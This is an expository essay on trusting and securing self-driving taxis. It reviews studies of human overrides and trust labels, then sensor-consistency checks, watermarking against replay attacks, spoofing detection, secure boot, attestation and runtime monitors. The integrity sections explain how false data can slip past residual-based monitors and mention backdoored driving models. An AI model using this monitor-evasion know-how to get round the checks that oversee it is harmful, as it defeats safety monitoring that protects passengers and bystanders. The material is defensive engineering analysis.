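People can misuse an override, so a machine that they trust more for having one may be less safe. One Coventry driver crashed seconds after taking over from a car that was driving normally. In the first round of the third forecasting study, people who could freely adjust the model's forecasts also made significantly larger errors than people who had to accept them (p = 0.021).

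Dietvorst and colleagues reply that without an adjustable model, people would often use no model at all. In the second round, people who relied entirely on their own judgement were off by 24.50 percentiles on average, compared with 18.20 for those who used the model unaltered, 20.25 for those who adjusted it freely, and 17.90 for those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles. These people had chosen their method, so the groups may have differed in skill. But people randomly given the option of limited adjustment also did better than those given the option of free adjustment.

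These errors can be combined with the choices in the laboratory study, which used the same task. If 32% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.32 × 18.20 + 0.68 × 24.50, or about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use a model with limited adjustment, it is 0.76 × 17.90 + 0.24 × 24.50, or about 19.5. Allowing adjustment hardly changes the model's accuracy, but it reduces the average error because more people use the model.

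The reply applies less well to a car. Forecasting errors are mostly moderate, and a small adjustment can do only moderate harm or good. A driver about to hit a motorcyclist may need the full range of the steering, so limiting the override to small corrections could make it useless. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments may help when people have information the algorithm lacks, as a passenger does when she can see a van the taxi's sensors have missed.

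Whether an override makes a machine safer depends on three probabilities. Let p be the chance that the machine really is about to crash when a person intervenes, s the chance that the intervention then prevents the crash, and h the chance that an unnecessary intervention causes one. The override prevents more crashes than it causes if:

p > h / (s + h)

If an intervention prevents half of the crashes that were about to happen (s = 0.5) and one unnecessary intervention in a hundred causes a crash (h = 0.01), the override is worthwhile as long as at least 2% of interventions are necessary. If startled people crash in 5% of unnecessary interventions, at least 9% must be necessary. Better driving software makes genuine emergencies rarer, so the share of interventions that are necessary (p) falls unless people also get better at telling when something is wrong. A display could make them better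 at this if it is truthful and worse if it is false.

The design of the override affects h. Handing the steering wheel to a passenger who has been reading is dangerous even on a quiet road. A button that makes the taxi slow down and pull over requires much less of her, but it relies on the taxi's software to find a safe place to stop.

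## Experiments on labels and assurances

Passengers can't inspect the software that an override may rely on. Schlicker and colleagues' cue model predicts that passengers' trust will change with what they hear about the software, even if the software stays the same. Several research groups have tested this by varying only the wording of an explanation, message or label. The wording usually affected people's beliefs about a device more than their willingness to use it.

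### Explaining protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that makes a program and its data hard for the machine's other software to read or alter. It also supports attestation. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested ways of explaining these environments to non-experts. Many Android phones already contain one, but only about 7% of participants were familiar with the idea.

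In the first of two surveys, 469 US adults imagined joining a medical research study and buying a smart-home device. Both the study and the device would collect personal data, store it in the cloud and protect it with a trusted execution environment. Only some scenarios involved AI. Each participant read one of 12 explanations, which varied in their opening (about hardware, about trust, or vague), in whether their language was technical or plain, and in whether they included a sentence about a specific threat.

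Plain language helped people understand who could access the data, and naming a threat helped them understand that the protection works against malicious software elsewhere on the computer. But no wording significantly changed people's willingness to take part or buy. In all four scenarios, between 20% and 22.4% were definitely willing and about half were "maybe" willing, so the involvement of AI made little difference either. Plain language made people feel significantly safer in the smart home scenario without AI, but this was the only significant result among 32 comparisons of wordings on willingness and safety, so it could be a coincidence.

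The first survey compared explanations only with one another. In the second, with 497 people, some participants received no explanation and some received a list of frequently asked questions. Among those who received any information, 80.3% said the trusted execution environment made them feel their data was definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none. About half of the people given no information therefore found it reassuring while knowing little more than its name.

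This reassurance didn't make people more willing to use the technology. For each outcome, McCall and colleagues report 20 comparisons between people who received a given explanation or question list and people who didn't. The informed group felt safer overall in 19 of the 20, although none of the differences was significant on its own. The informed group was more willing to use the technology in 10 comparisons and less willing in the other 10. The comparisons share participants, so they aren't 20 independent tests, but the pattern suggests a small effect on the feeling of safety and none on willingness.

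One reason may be that people had worries that protected hardware can't address. In the first survey, 23 participants asked about people behaving maliciously, including researchers with legitimate access to the data.

The surveys also showed signs of overtrust. In the first, people correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about the technology's features but only 71.5% of those about its limits. The list of frequently asked questions improved some answers about features but significantly worsened two about limits. The questions about limits were harder because people had to infer the answers rather than recall them. Still, when a company adds reassuring technical detail, customers may come to believe that the technology protects them from more than it does.

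### Calling a car trustworthy

A company could also use a reassuring word instead of an explanation. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people online a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then judged three scenarios about AI that assists drivers and answered eight questions about accepting it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in driving with the AI was 3.42 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group. The 95% range for this difference was −0.04 to 0.18 points, so the choice of word made little or no difference to confidence. Intention to use the technology didn't differ significantly between the groups.

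The "trustworthy" group did agree more that automotive AI would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). A standard correction for asking eight questions lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, which only the second result meets. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that even this result may reflect the text the group read, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. Everyone read a favourable word, so the experiment can't show how either word compares with no label.

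*Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* (Hurst and Sintov, 2022) used much stronger contrasts. In the last of its four studies, about 940 people each read one of eight messages about an autonomous vehicle or its maker. The message described the vehicle or maker as skilled or unskilled, and as high or low in moral integrity, which covered openness and concern for passengers and the public.

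| What the message praised instead of criticising | Rise in intention to adopt | Rise in policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity of vehicle or maker | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Competence of the vehicle | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Competence of the maker | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

Praise for moral integrity had a similar effect whether it concerned the car or the company. The effect was small, accounting for 1.7% of the variation in intentions and 1% of the variation in policy support. The messages changed beliefs more. Participants rated the vehicle's moral integrity 5.08 after reading praise and 3.93 after reading criticism, and the maker's 5.22 and 3.52. Nobody read a neutral message, so criticism may have lowered the scores as much as praise raised them.

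The messages described no real vehicle, so any trust they added came from the words alone. Hurst and Sintov themselves call it "clearly misleading" to tell customers that a vehicle is operating with integrity. They suggest the car could show consideration instead, for example by giving cyclists more room or using passengers' names. Giving cyclists more room actually changes how the car drives, but using a passenger's name is a much poorer cue, and the ransomware in the Coventry motorway study did that too.

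### How choices reveal a price

In choice experiments, researchers show people sets of products with different combinations of features and infer from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Unlike ratings or stated intentions, these choices require people to give up one thing to get another.

Suppose passengers choose between two taxis that differ only in price and in whether an independent body has certified the software. When both cost $10, 73% choose the certified one. When certification adds $2, only 50% do. A common model gives each feature a fixed effect on the logarithm of the odds:

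ln(odds of choosing the certified taxi) = b − a × (extra price in dollars)

At equal prices the odds are 0.73/0.27, and their logarithm is about 1, so b = 1. When the certified taxi costs $2 extra, the odds are even and their logarithm is 0, so a = 0.5. Certification is therefore worth b/a = $2. The model also predicts that 62% would choose the certified taxi at $1 extra and 27% at $4 extra, although nobody has yet made those choices.

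Researchers often convert such results into importance percentages by comparing the largest difference each feature can make. If prices vary by $4, price can change the logarithm by 2 and certification by 1, so certification gets a third of the weight. If prices vary by only $1, certification gets two-thirds. The passengers' preferences are the same in both cases, so an importance percentage means little unless readers know the price range.

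*Security Update Labels* (2019) applied this kind of analysis to connected consumer products and found that the importance of security depended on the type of product. For automated vehicles, Huang and Qian (2025) found in *Consumer Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Data Privacy in Automated Vehicles* that people's choices were affected by the price of privacy protection, who owned the data and where it was stored. These features concern who holds the data, so the results don't measure what people would pay for assurance that nobody has altered it.

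### What buyers will pay for

The most detailed price data come from studies of connected household devices. In *Ask the Experts* (2020), Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues asked 22 privacy and security specialists, over three rounds, what a label for such devices should contain, and interviewed 15 device owners.

In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues later surveyed 1,371 people, testing 33 possible statements from such a label, one at a time, for a smart speaker or a smart light bulb. They found that the statements affected perceived risk more than willingness to buy. Of the statements that reduced perceived risk, the one reporting that the device had undergone internal and external security audits reduced it least. It multiplied the odds of lower perceived risk by 2.7 compared with a statement that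 the device used data only to perform its function, while a statement about automatic security updates multiplied them by 9.9.

People gave little weight to the external audit, a highly relevant cue because it is one of the few items on the label that involve an outsider checking the maker's claims. They were also less confident that they understood the audit item, and 22% answered a simple question about it incorrectly. Honest disclosure could increase perceived risk, as it did when a label stated that the maker fixed security flaws within an average of one month. Industry guidelines suggest a month for the most severe flaws, but most participants wanted fixes within days.

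*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, by Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, used a price list to measure what people would pay. The researchers told 130 potential buyers they could earn a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 device called Model X. In each row, participants might choose between a $35 coupon for a version without security updates and a coupon for a version with automatic updates. The second coupon shrank from $35 to $10 down the list. Someone who preferred updates with a $20 coupon, but not with a $15 one, valued them at between $15 and $20. The researchers promised to honour one row at random, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. In fact, Model X didn't exist, and everyone got a $10 bonus.

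| Improvement | Estimated premium |
|---|---|
| Cloud data that doesn't identify the user, instead of data that does | $13.31 |
| Password instead of no access control | $12.74 |
| Manual security updates instead of none | $12.53 |
| Automatic security updates instead of none | $12.26 |
| Automatic security updates instead of manual ones | $5.75 |
| Multi-factor authentication instead of a password | −$2.63 (not significant) |

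These premiums are relative to a reference improvement, a device that stops using data for personalisation. In the model, that improvement is worth about zero to a buyer who can't define the terms on the label. Buyers who defined the terms correctly would pay about $4 more for any improvement. A company can't add the premiums together as if they were fixed prices. Going from no updates to manual and then automatic ones comes to about $18, but going straight to automatic ones comes to about $12. Each estimate is uncertain by about $5 either way, so chance may explain the gap.

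The study also tested the label "no access control", which meant that the user couldn't restrict who had access. Sixty percent misunderstood it, and almost all of them thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device. One participant wrote, "It means that I completely control how the device works." A taxi passenger could misread a statement about control in the same way.

In a second phase with 50 people, participants were willing to pay significantly more for a device with no security information than for one whose label disclosed risky practices. They assumed the unlabelled device was much like others on the market. A maker with poor security therefore does better by leaving the label off, so in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), Emami-Naeini recommends making the label mandatory.

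Even accurate prices would probably understate the value of security to society. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) note that insecure devices often harm third parties, which gives buyers less reason to pay for protection. If an intruder takes over a taxi, the victim may be a cyclist who had no say in the passenger's choice of taxi.

### Protections people can see and operate

Some protections need no label, because people can see how they work. Covering a laptop's camera with tape is a familiar example. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, propose three principles for designing such protections: people should change the sensor's state by a physical action, be able to see that state, and have the sensor turn on only when they intend it to. They illustrate the principles with three prototypes:

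- A webcam cover made of a film that stays opaque unless a current runs through it. The user presses a button to clear the film, and it turns opaque by itself when the camera's indicator light goes off.
- A microphone in a hinged case, powered by light. Closing the case visibly breaks the connection between the power source and the electronics.
- A contactless tag with a gap in its antenna. Pressing the tag pushes red conductive ink across the gap so that a reader can scan it, and releasing it draws the ink back.

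In separate experiments with 20, 16 and 17 people, participants trusted each prototype more than existing products, such as manual webcam covers and an ordinary smart speaker. The researchers defined trust narrowly, as the belief that the device would not capture or reveal data against the user's wishes. The samples were small, and participants in the first two experiments either already used webcam covers or worried about smart speakers, so other people might care less.

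These protections address distrust that a label may not remove. People doubt the mute button on a smart speaker even when it prevents recording, because they can't see how it works. The prototypes give them a cue that depends directly on the mechanism. If a remote intruder switches off the camera's indicator light to record in secret, the film turns opaque and blocks the camera's view.

Visible protection can still mislead. Do and colleagues cite evidence that the metal sleeves some people use to shield contactless cards may not fully block the signal. Their own designs defend against remote attackers, not against somebody who can open the device, so they don't demonstrate tamper resistance. A dishonest maker could also hide a second battery in the microphone, and the visible gap in the wiring would then not prove that the microphone had no power.

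The approach is also hard to extend to a taxi's data and software. A passenger can see a cover over a cabin camera, but covering the cameras that watch the road would stop the taxi from driving. She could perhaps see a separate cable running from the stop button to the brakes, but not whether an update server is intact. As Do and colleagues accept, users usually have no access to what happens to data after a sensor collects it.

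### When added trust is warranted

The main worry about labels is that they can raise trust without any change in the machine. The experiments partly support this worry. Favourable messages about an imaginary vehicle raised people's intention to adopt one, and buyers offered about $12 for updates to a device that didn't exist. How much trust a label justifies depends on how easily a bad product can get it.

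Suppose that half of 200 taxi companies protect their software well. If companies award themselves the label, perhaps 90 of the good ones and 80 of the bad ones display it. A passenger who sees the label then has a 90 in 170 chance, or 53%, of riding with a good company, which is barely better than choosing at random. If inspectors give the label to the same 90 good companies but only 5 bad ones, her chance rises to 90 in 95, or 95%. A missing label also becomes informative, because only 10 of the 105 companies without one are good. But the passenger sees the same label under both schemes, so unless she knows who awards it, her trust may rise by the same amount in each case.

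The added trust is warranted only if a taxi without the property described by the label can't get the label or soon loses it. This requires an inspector who can examine the taxi and withdraw the label, and who doesn't lose money by doing so. The label should also be specific. An inspector can prove or disprove that a taxi is "running approved software", but "secure" could mean almost anything. Even if the more specific label is true, it justifies trust only in the software's integrity, not in how well the taxi drives.

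The label also has to be current, because last year's inspection shows little about software that the company or an intruder has since replaced. Attestation could help if each taxi had to pass a fresh check before a light in the cabin turned green. The light would have to work independently of the taxi's main computer, like a stop button with its own circuit.

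## Technical tests of data, software and hardware integrity

An inspector who certifies the integrity of a taxi's data or software needs tests that an altered taxi would fail. Engineers test sensor readings by checking whether the readings agree with one another and with the vehicle's motion. They test software by comparing what is installed on the device with the approved version. Many of these tests use secret keys, so they also depend on hardware that an intruder can't easily open.

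### Messages that arrive unaltered

A distance reading travels from the sensor to the driving model as a message. The sensor can attach a short code computed from the message and a secret key that the receiver also holds. The receiver repeats the computation, and if someone has changed the message on the way, the two codes will almost certainly differ. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, notes that CAN, a network that carries messages between components inside vehicles, has no built-in security.

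A valid authentication code shows that a message came from a holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since, but the message may still be false. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, describe driverless cars competing to cross a junction first, where one car might send false data over a secure channel. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023), in *How Physicality Enables Trust*, write that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness" and recommend checking a device's reports against physical evidence. For example, researchers have used the direction of incoming radio signals to expose one robot posing as several.

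A message can also arrive intact but late. Hamad and Steinhorst describe attacks that delay the messages devices use to synchronise their clocks, without changing their content. If a vehicle is moving towards a stationary van at 15 metres per second, a camera image that is 0.2 seconds old shows the van 3 metres further away than it is.

### Three sensors and one position

To find out whether readings are plausible, engineers compare ones that ought to agree. They usually start from this model:

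z = H·x + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities, and e is the list of sensor errors. H is a table of known numbers that converts the unknown quantities into the readings they should produce. The engineer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, using weights W that make precise sensors count for more:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residual, z − H·x̂, is the difference between the readings and the values predicted from the estimate. If the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

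Suppose three equally precise sensors measure the taxi's position along a lane, in metres. That position is the only unknown, every entry in H is 1, and the best estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Change to the readings | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 added to the first | 15.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.67 | 3.33, −1.57, −1.77 | 16.7 |
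| 5 added to the first two | 15.0, 15.1, 9.9 | 13.33 | 1.67, 1.77, −3.43 | 17.7 |
| 5 added to all three | 15.0, 15.1, 14.9 | 15.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.02 |

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. If the sensors' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the sum of squares divided by 0.1² follows a chi-square distribution with m − n = 2 degrees of freedom. The chance that it exceeds a value t when nothing is wrong is e^(−t/2). For a 1% chance of a false alarm, t is 9.2 and the threshold for the sum of squares is 0.092.

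A 1% chance of a false alarm per check is far too high for a taxi that runs this check ten times a second, because it would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. With a chance of one in a million, the average gap is about 28 hours. But the threshold rises to 0.28, and one sensor must then shift by about 0.64 metres, up from about 0.37, before it is likely to set off the alarm.

When someone has altered a single reading, that reading has the largest residual, so engineers can discard it and repeat the test. In the third row of the table, two readings are false, and the largest residual belongs to the only correct sensor. The test still raises an alarm, but discarding the reading with the largest residual would leave the taxi with the two false ones.

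The last row has no alarm. The estimate is wrong by 5 metres, but the residuals are exactly the same as when nothing was wrong.

### Why agreement isn't enough

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result behind that last row. Grid operators estimate the state of a network from its meters and use residuals to find bad readings. If the false additions to the readings have the form H·c, for any list of numbers c, the estimate shifts by c and the residual stays the same:

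(z + H·c) − H·(x̂ + c) = z − H·x̂

In the three-sensor example, c is 5. A false set of readings passes the test if it exactly matches what the sensors would report in another possible state.

Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations of standard model grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, changing 10 of them was enough in most cases to shift one estimated quantity by a chosen amount. They point out that an attacker would need to control the right meters and know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain. The simulations used a simplified linear model of power flow.

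A consistency check therefore needs at least one source that the attacker can't alter. If the third sensor in the example has independent protection, the attacker can change only the other two, as in the third row. The alarm sounds, and engineers know which sensor to trust. A system with n unknown quantities needs at least n protected sensors, placed so that their readings alone determine all n quantities. Any false shift in the estimate then conflicts with at least one protected reading, although shifts smaller than the normal sensor errors can still go unnoticed.

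The sources also have to be independent. Three position sensors that send their readings through one unprotected computer count as a single source, because an intruder who breaks into that computer can change all three readings.

### A random signal in the commands

In a replay attack, someone records genuine readings and later substitutes them for the live ones while the machine does something else. The recorded readings are consistent because they were accurate when recorded. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate et al., 2025) studies a defence called physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small, secret random signal to each command. The machine responds to the signal, so live readings contain traces of it, while recorded readings contain traces of an older signal.

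Suppose a machine moves by exactly the amount commanded, and predictions of its next reading have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The random signal also has a standard deviation of 0.1. With live readings, the variance of the residual is 0.1² = 0.01. During a replay, the readings lack the current signal and contain the old one. Each of these differences adds 0.01, so the variance is 0.03.

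A single reading can't reliably distinguish a variance of 0.01 from one of 0.03, but a series of readings can. If the company accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, a test on 10 readings misses about a third of replays, while a test on 50 misses fewer than 1 in 500. Engineers can therefore make the test more reliable by collecting more readings, which takes longer, or by strengthening the signal, which makes the machine shake more.

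Aftabi and colleagues trained software to adjust the strength of the signal as suspicion rises and falls. In simulations, a version trained only to detect replays did so immediately, but it disturbed the machine's performance about 100 times as much as a version trained to balance detection with performance. The balanced version needed about one reading on average to detect a replay, compared with 34 for a version trained only to save energy.

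They also tried the method on a physical stepper motor of the kind used in 3D printers. During a replay, the detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings. This shows that the method can work on real hardware with delays and timing errors, but one replay is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to machines that steer by camera. A learned model predicts how a compressed version of the camera image should change after each command, and the detector compares this prediction with the image that arrives. The paper tests the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without touching a moving human arm.

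The detector caught none of 30 replays without the random signal and 29 of 30 with it, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, its estimate had crossed the threshold before the replay began. With the signal, it also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, which gives a 95% range of about 8% to 39% for the false-alarm rate. A factory could hardly accept a robot that stopped without cause in one run out of five. The delay would matter more in a taxi, which at 15 metres per second covers about 18 metres in 1.23 seconds, nearly its whole stopping distance.

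Neither of these two studies tested the method on a car. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) describes a road test with two cars in which researchers added random signals to the braking of a self-driving Lincoln and recovered them from speeds measured by a roadside radar. The aim was to match the car they could see to its network address, so the test didn't involve an attack. However, it shows that a real car's motion can carry such a signal clearly enough for outside equipment to detect it.

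A test that uses a random signal still needs a protected source. If someone adds 5 metres to every live position reading, the readings still respond to each command, so the test may find nothing wrong. The method also fails if an intruder learns the signal.

### False satellite positions on the road

Driverless cars can check the position they get from satellites against data from Wi-Fi, mobile phone masts and motion sensors. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, tested such checks against spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals. They treated the other sources as protected, assuming that the attacker couldn't falsify them.

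They report three measures. The true-positive rate is the share of false positions the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine positions it flags. Delay is the time from the start of the attack to the first alarm. The true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every position has a true-positive rate of 100%.

Liu and Papadimitratos tested their method on data from a simulated self-driving car combined with simulated network signals. Using network positions alone, it flagged 81–96% of false positions at false-alarm rates of 5–15%. They also tested it on four Android phones mounted in a vehicle and exposed to real spoofing at Jammertest 2024 in Bleik, Norway. There it flagged only 36–54% at the same false-alarm rates. Adding motion sensors improved detection by up to 7% in the simulation and up to 32% in Norway.

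Even the lowest of these false-positive rates would be a problem for a taxi. At one position per second, a rate of 5% means 180 false flags an hour. Waiting for several flags in a row before stopping the taxi would reduce false alarms but increase the delay. Liu and Papadimitratos did not investigate this. They report delays of up to about 5 to 12 seconds for the methods that relied on motion sensors alone. A taxi moving at 15 metres per second would travel 75 to 180 metres in that time.

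Detecting the attack also doesn't establish the taxi's exact position. In Norway, the false satellite positions had a median error of 170 metres. Reconstructing the positions from network data reduced this to 31 metres, which is still far too much for staying in a lane. In the simulation, the median error fell from 22 metres to 1.6.

*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), which also uses Jammertest data, reports a true-positive rate 9–18% better than detection based on Google Play and network positions, at false-positive rates of 5–10%. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures delay, but only for two attacks, and describes the result as illustrative. Its detector also sometimes crossed the alarm threshold during normal driving.

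### From a simulator to a real plant

The drop from 81–96% to 36–54% doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the two tests also differed in equipment, surroundings and attacks. Blakely (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, testing 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added disturbances modelled on cyber attacks to recordings of normal operation from both systems, constructing the disturbances in the same way for each.

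Blakely also set the false-positive rate before seeing any results. The detectors that judge every sample do so every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a 0.1% rate means about three false alarms a day and a 1% rate means about 29. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged at the 0.1% rate. The classical detectors use long-established statistical methods, such as learning how readings normally vary together.

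| Disturbance and type of detector | Simulated plant | Real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Flow oscillation, classical | 100% | 6% |
| Five other disturbances, classical | 100% | 100% |
| Replay, classical | 0% | 0% |
| All seven disturbances, neural network | 0–100% | 0–12% |

Simulated results were a good guide for five disturbances and a very poor one for flow oscillation. The neural networks did much worse on the real plant. But the percentages for classical detectors somewhat overstate how well they would work in practice, because Blakely selected the best detector for each disturbance after the fact, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which attack to prepare for.

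These rates are per sample, so a detector that flags 6% of attack samples may detect more than 6% of attacks. If each sample had an independent 6% chance of being flagged, the detector would flag at least one of 50 samples (25 minutes of data) about 95% of the time. In practice, neighbouring samples resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower.

None of the detectors, all of them passive, caught the replay on either plant. Adding a random signal to the commands is meant to reveal replays that passive detectors miss. On the real plant, one detector, designed to find sudden changes, also did no better than chance at detecting a constant offset. Adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged, much as adding 5 to all three position sensors left the residuals unchanged.

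The comparison has limits. The chemical process and the sodium loop are different kinds of system, as well as differing in whether they are simulated, and Blakely accepts that the study can't separate the two factors. The disturbances on the real plant were changes to recorded data, so nobody tested whether an attacker could physically produce them. The detectors had also trained on the undisturbed data from the same period, which may have helped some more than others.

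The detectors' ranking carried over between the two plants somewhat better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, about 22% of detector pairs changed order. Because there were so few detectors, Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one. A laboratory comparison may therefore help an engineer choose which detectors to try, but the engineer still has to measure their performance on the actual machine.

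False alarms are easier to measure than detection, because a company only needs to run the detector during normal operation. Measuring detection requires attacks, and Hamad and Steinhorst explain that realistic attack data are scarce because of confidentiality, the cost of hardware, and legal restrictions on attacking safety-critical systems. Simulated attacks can fill some of the gap, but somebody has to check that they are realistic.

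A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that people will take alarms seriously. Three false alarms a day come to about 1,100 a year. If there is one real attack a year, an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 99.9% of the time. The operator's distrust of each alarm would be well calibrated, but it would make the detector useless.

### Checking software against an approved version

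Engineers can test software much more exactly than sensor readings, because they know what every bit of the software should be. They use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another file with the same value.

A hash alone isn't enough, because an intruder who replaces a file can compute a new hash and replace that too. The company therefore adds a digital signature, computed from the hash with a private key. Every taxi holds the matching public key, which it can use to verify signatures but not to create them. If the signature is valid, the file is the one the holder of the private key signed.

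Secure boot applies this check each time the taxi starts. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature on the next program before running it. That program verifies the operating system, which verifies the driving software and its learned model. If a signature is wrong, the taxi either does not start or loads a safe replacement. Every step relies on the one before it, so the first program and the public key need the strongest protection.

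An update system needs to reject old software as well as forged software. Suppose version 7 has a security flaw and the company fixes it in version 8. Version 7 still has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this rollback, the taxi keeps a counter in protected memory that can only increase, and rejects any version below it. If version 8 turns out to drive badly, the company can't return to version 7, so it has to fix the flaw in the old code and sign the result as version 9.

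These checks are harder to apply across a whole vehicle. According to Hamad and Steinhorst, a vehicle may contain 70 to 100 control units and more than 100 million lines of code from many suppliers. Many simple devices can't receive updates remotely, and one component with outdated software may give an attacker a way into the rest. A taxi with an up-to-date driving model may therefore still be running old software elsewhere.

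### Attestation and what it misses

Secure boot protects the taxi but doesn't tell the company what is running on it. Attestation does, in four steps:

1. **Challenge.** The company's server sends the taxi a new random number.
2. **Measurement.** A protected chip in the taxi retrieves a value that summarises the software. During startup, the taxi hashes each program before running it, and the chip combines that hash with the previous value. Changing any program, or the order in which they load, changes the final value.
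3. **Signed reply.** The chip signs the value and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. **Comparison.** The server verifies the signature, checks that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the value with the one that the approved software would produce.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a recording of an earlier valid reply. The random signal in a machine's commands protects against replay in the same way, because an old recording can't contain the right response to a new number or signal.

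A matching value shows only that the taxi loaded the approved software, so attestation can't reveal a flaw the software already had when it was approved, including one caused by poisoned training data. The company can hash its training data and record who changed them, but this shows only that the data haven't changed since the record began.

Finding a poisoned model takes a different kind of test, because ordinary road tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes NoiSec, a detector that looks for signs of backdoors and manipulated inputs in the noise in the data. Like other detectors, it will miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, so its results lack the near certainty of a hash comparison.

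The measurement describes the software only as it loads, so it may also miss changes that an intruder later makes in the computer's memory. It misses anything the taxi leaves out of the measurement, too. If the driving software downloads a new model file after startup without hashing it, the measurement will still match the expected value, whatever the file contains. Attestation doesn't cover sensor readings either, so approved software can still brake too late if it receives a falsified distance.

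### Tamper evidence, detection and response

An intruder who extracts a taxi's private keys can forge its attestation replies, and one who opens a sensor may be able to change readings before the sensor attaches a code to them. Engineers protect hardware in three main ways. A seal or coating shows that someone has tampered with the device, a switch or fine wire mesh can detect someone opening it as it happens, and the device can then respond, usually by erasing its keys.

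FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard from 2019, sets four levels of security for cryptographic modules, the components that store and use secret keys. These are its main physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no special defence against tampering |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door |
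| 4 | A complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases unprotected keys immediately |

The upper levels also cover attempts to disrupt a module with abnormal temperatures or voltages. The standard includes requirements for software and user authentication, and a module's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area. A module with excellent physical protection can therefore have a modest overall rating.

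Level 2 protects a taxi only if somebody inspects the seal, and a taxi may complete hundreds of rides between inspections. At Levels 3 and 4, the module reacts to tampering without an inspector, and the company can detect the result remotely. A taxi that has erased its attestation key can't sign the next reply, so the server has a reason to take it out of service. An ordinary breakdown could also cause a missing reply, so someone still has to find the cause.

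The rating covers only the module, so a taxi can keep its cryptographic keys in a Level 4 module and still have cameras that anyone can unscrew. For the residual test, at least one sensor needs protection along the whole path from its housing to the computer that compares the readings. Even then, somebody could cover the sensor or shine a light into it without opening anything.

Erasing keys can also be more dangerous in a moving vehicle than in a data centre. A server that loses its keys stops working, which is usually the safest outcome. A taxi that loses its keys while travelling at 15 metres per second can no longer verify messages from its own sensors, but it still has to stop without hitting anyone. It therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on those keys.

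## Technical tests of whether behaviour stays within limits

A self-driving taxi that has lost its cryptographic keys can still stop safely if it has a controller simple enough to work without them. Engineers also use simple controllers during ordinary driving to keep learned software within checkable limits. Some of the most important limits are very hard to test.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

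The usual design is called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as the taxi's learned driving model, normally chooses the speed and direction. A simple backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake in a straight line, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A runtime monitor switches between the two according to a rule. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned model may be very capable, but it has authority over the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold.

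The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary van. With the same brakes as before (6 m/s²), it needs 18.75 metres to stop once they take effect. If they take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor's command, the taxi covers another 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres first, so it needs 21.75 metres in total. If the monitor switches when the gap is smaller than that, even a perfect backup can't prevent a collision by braking.

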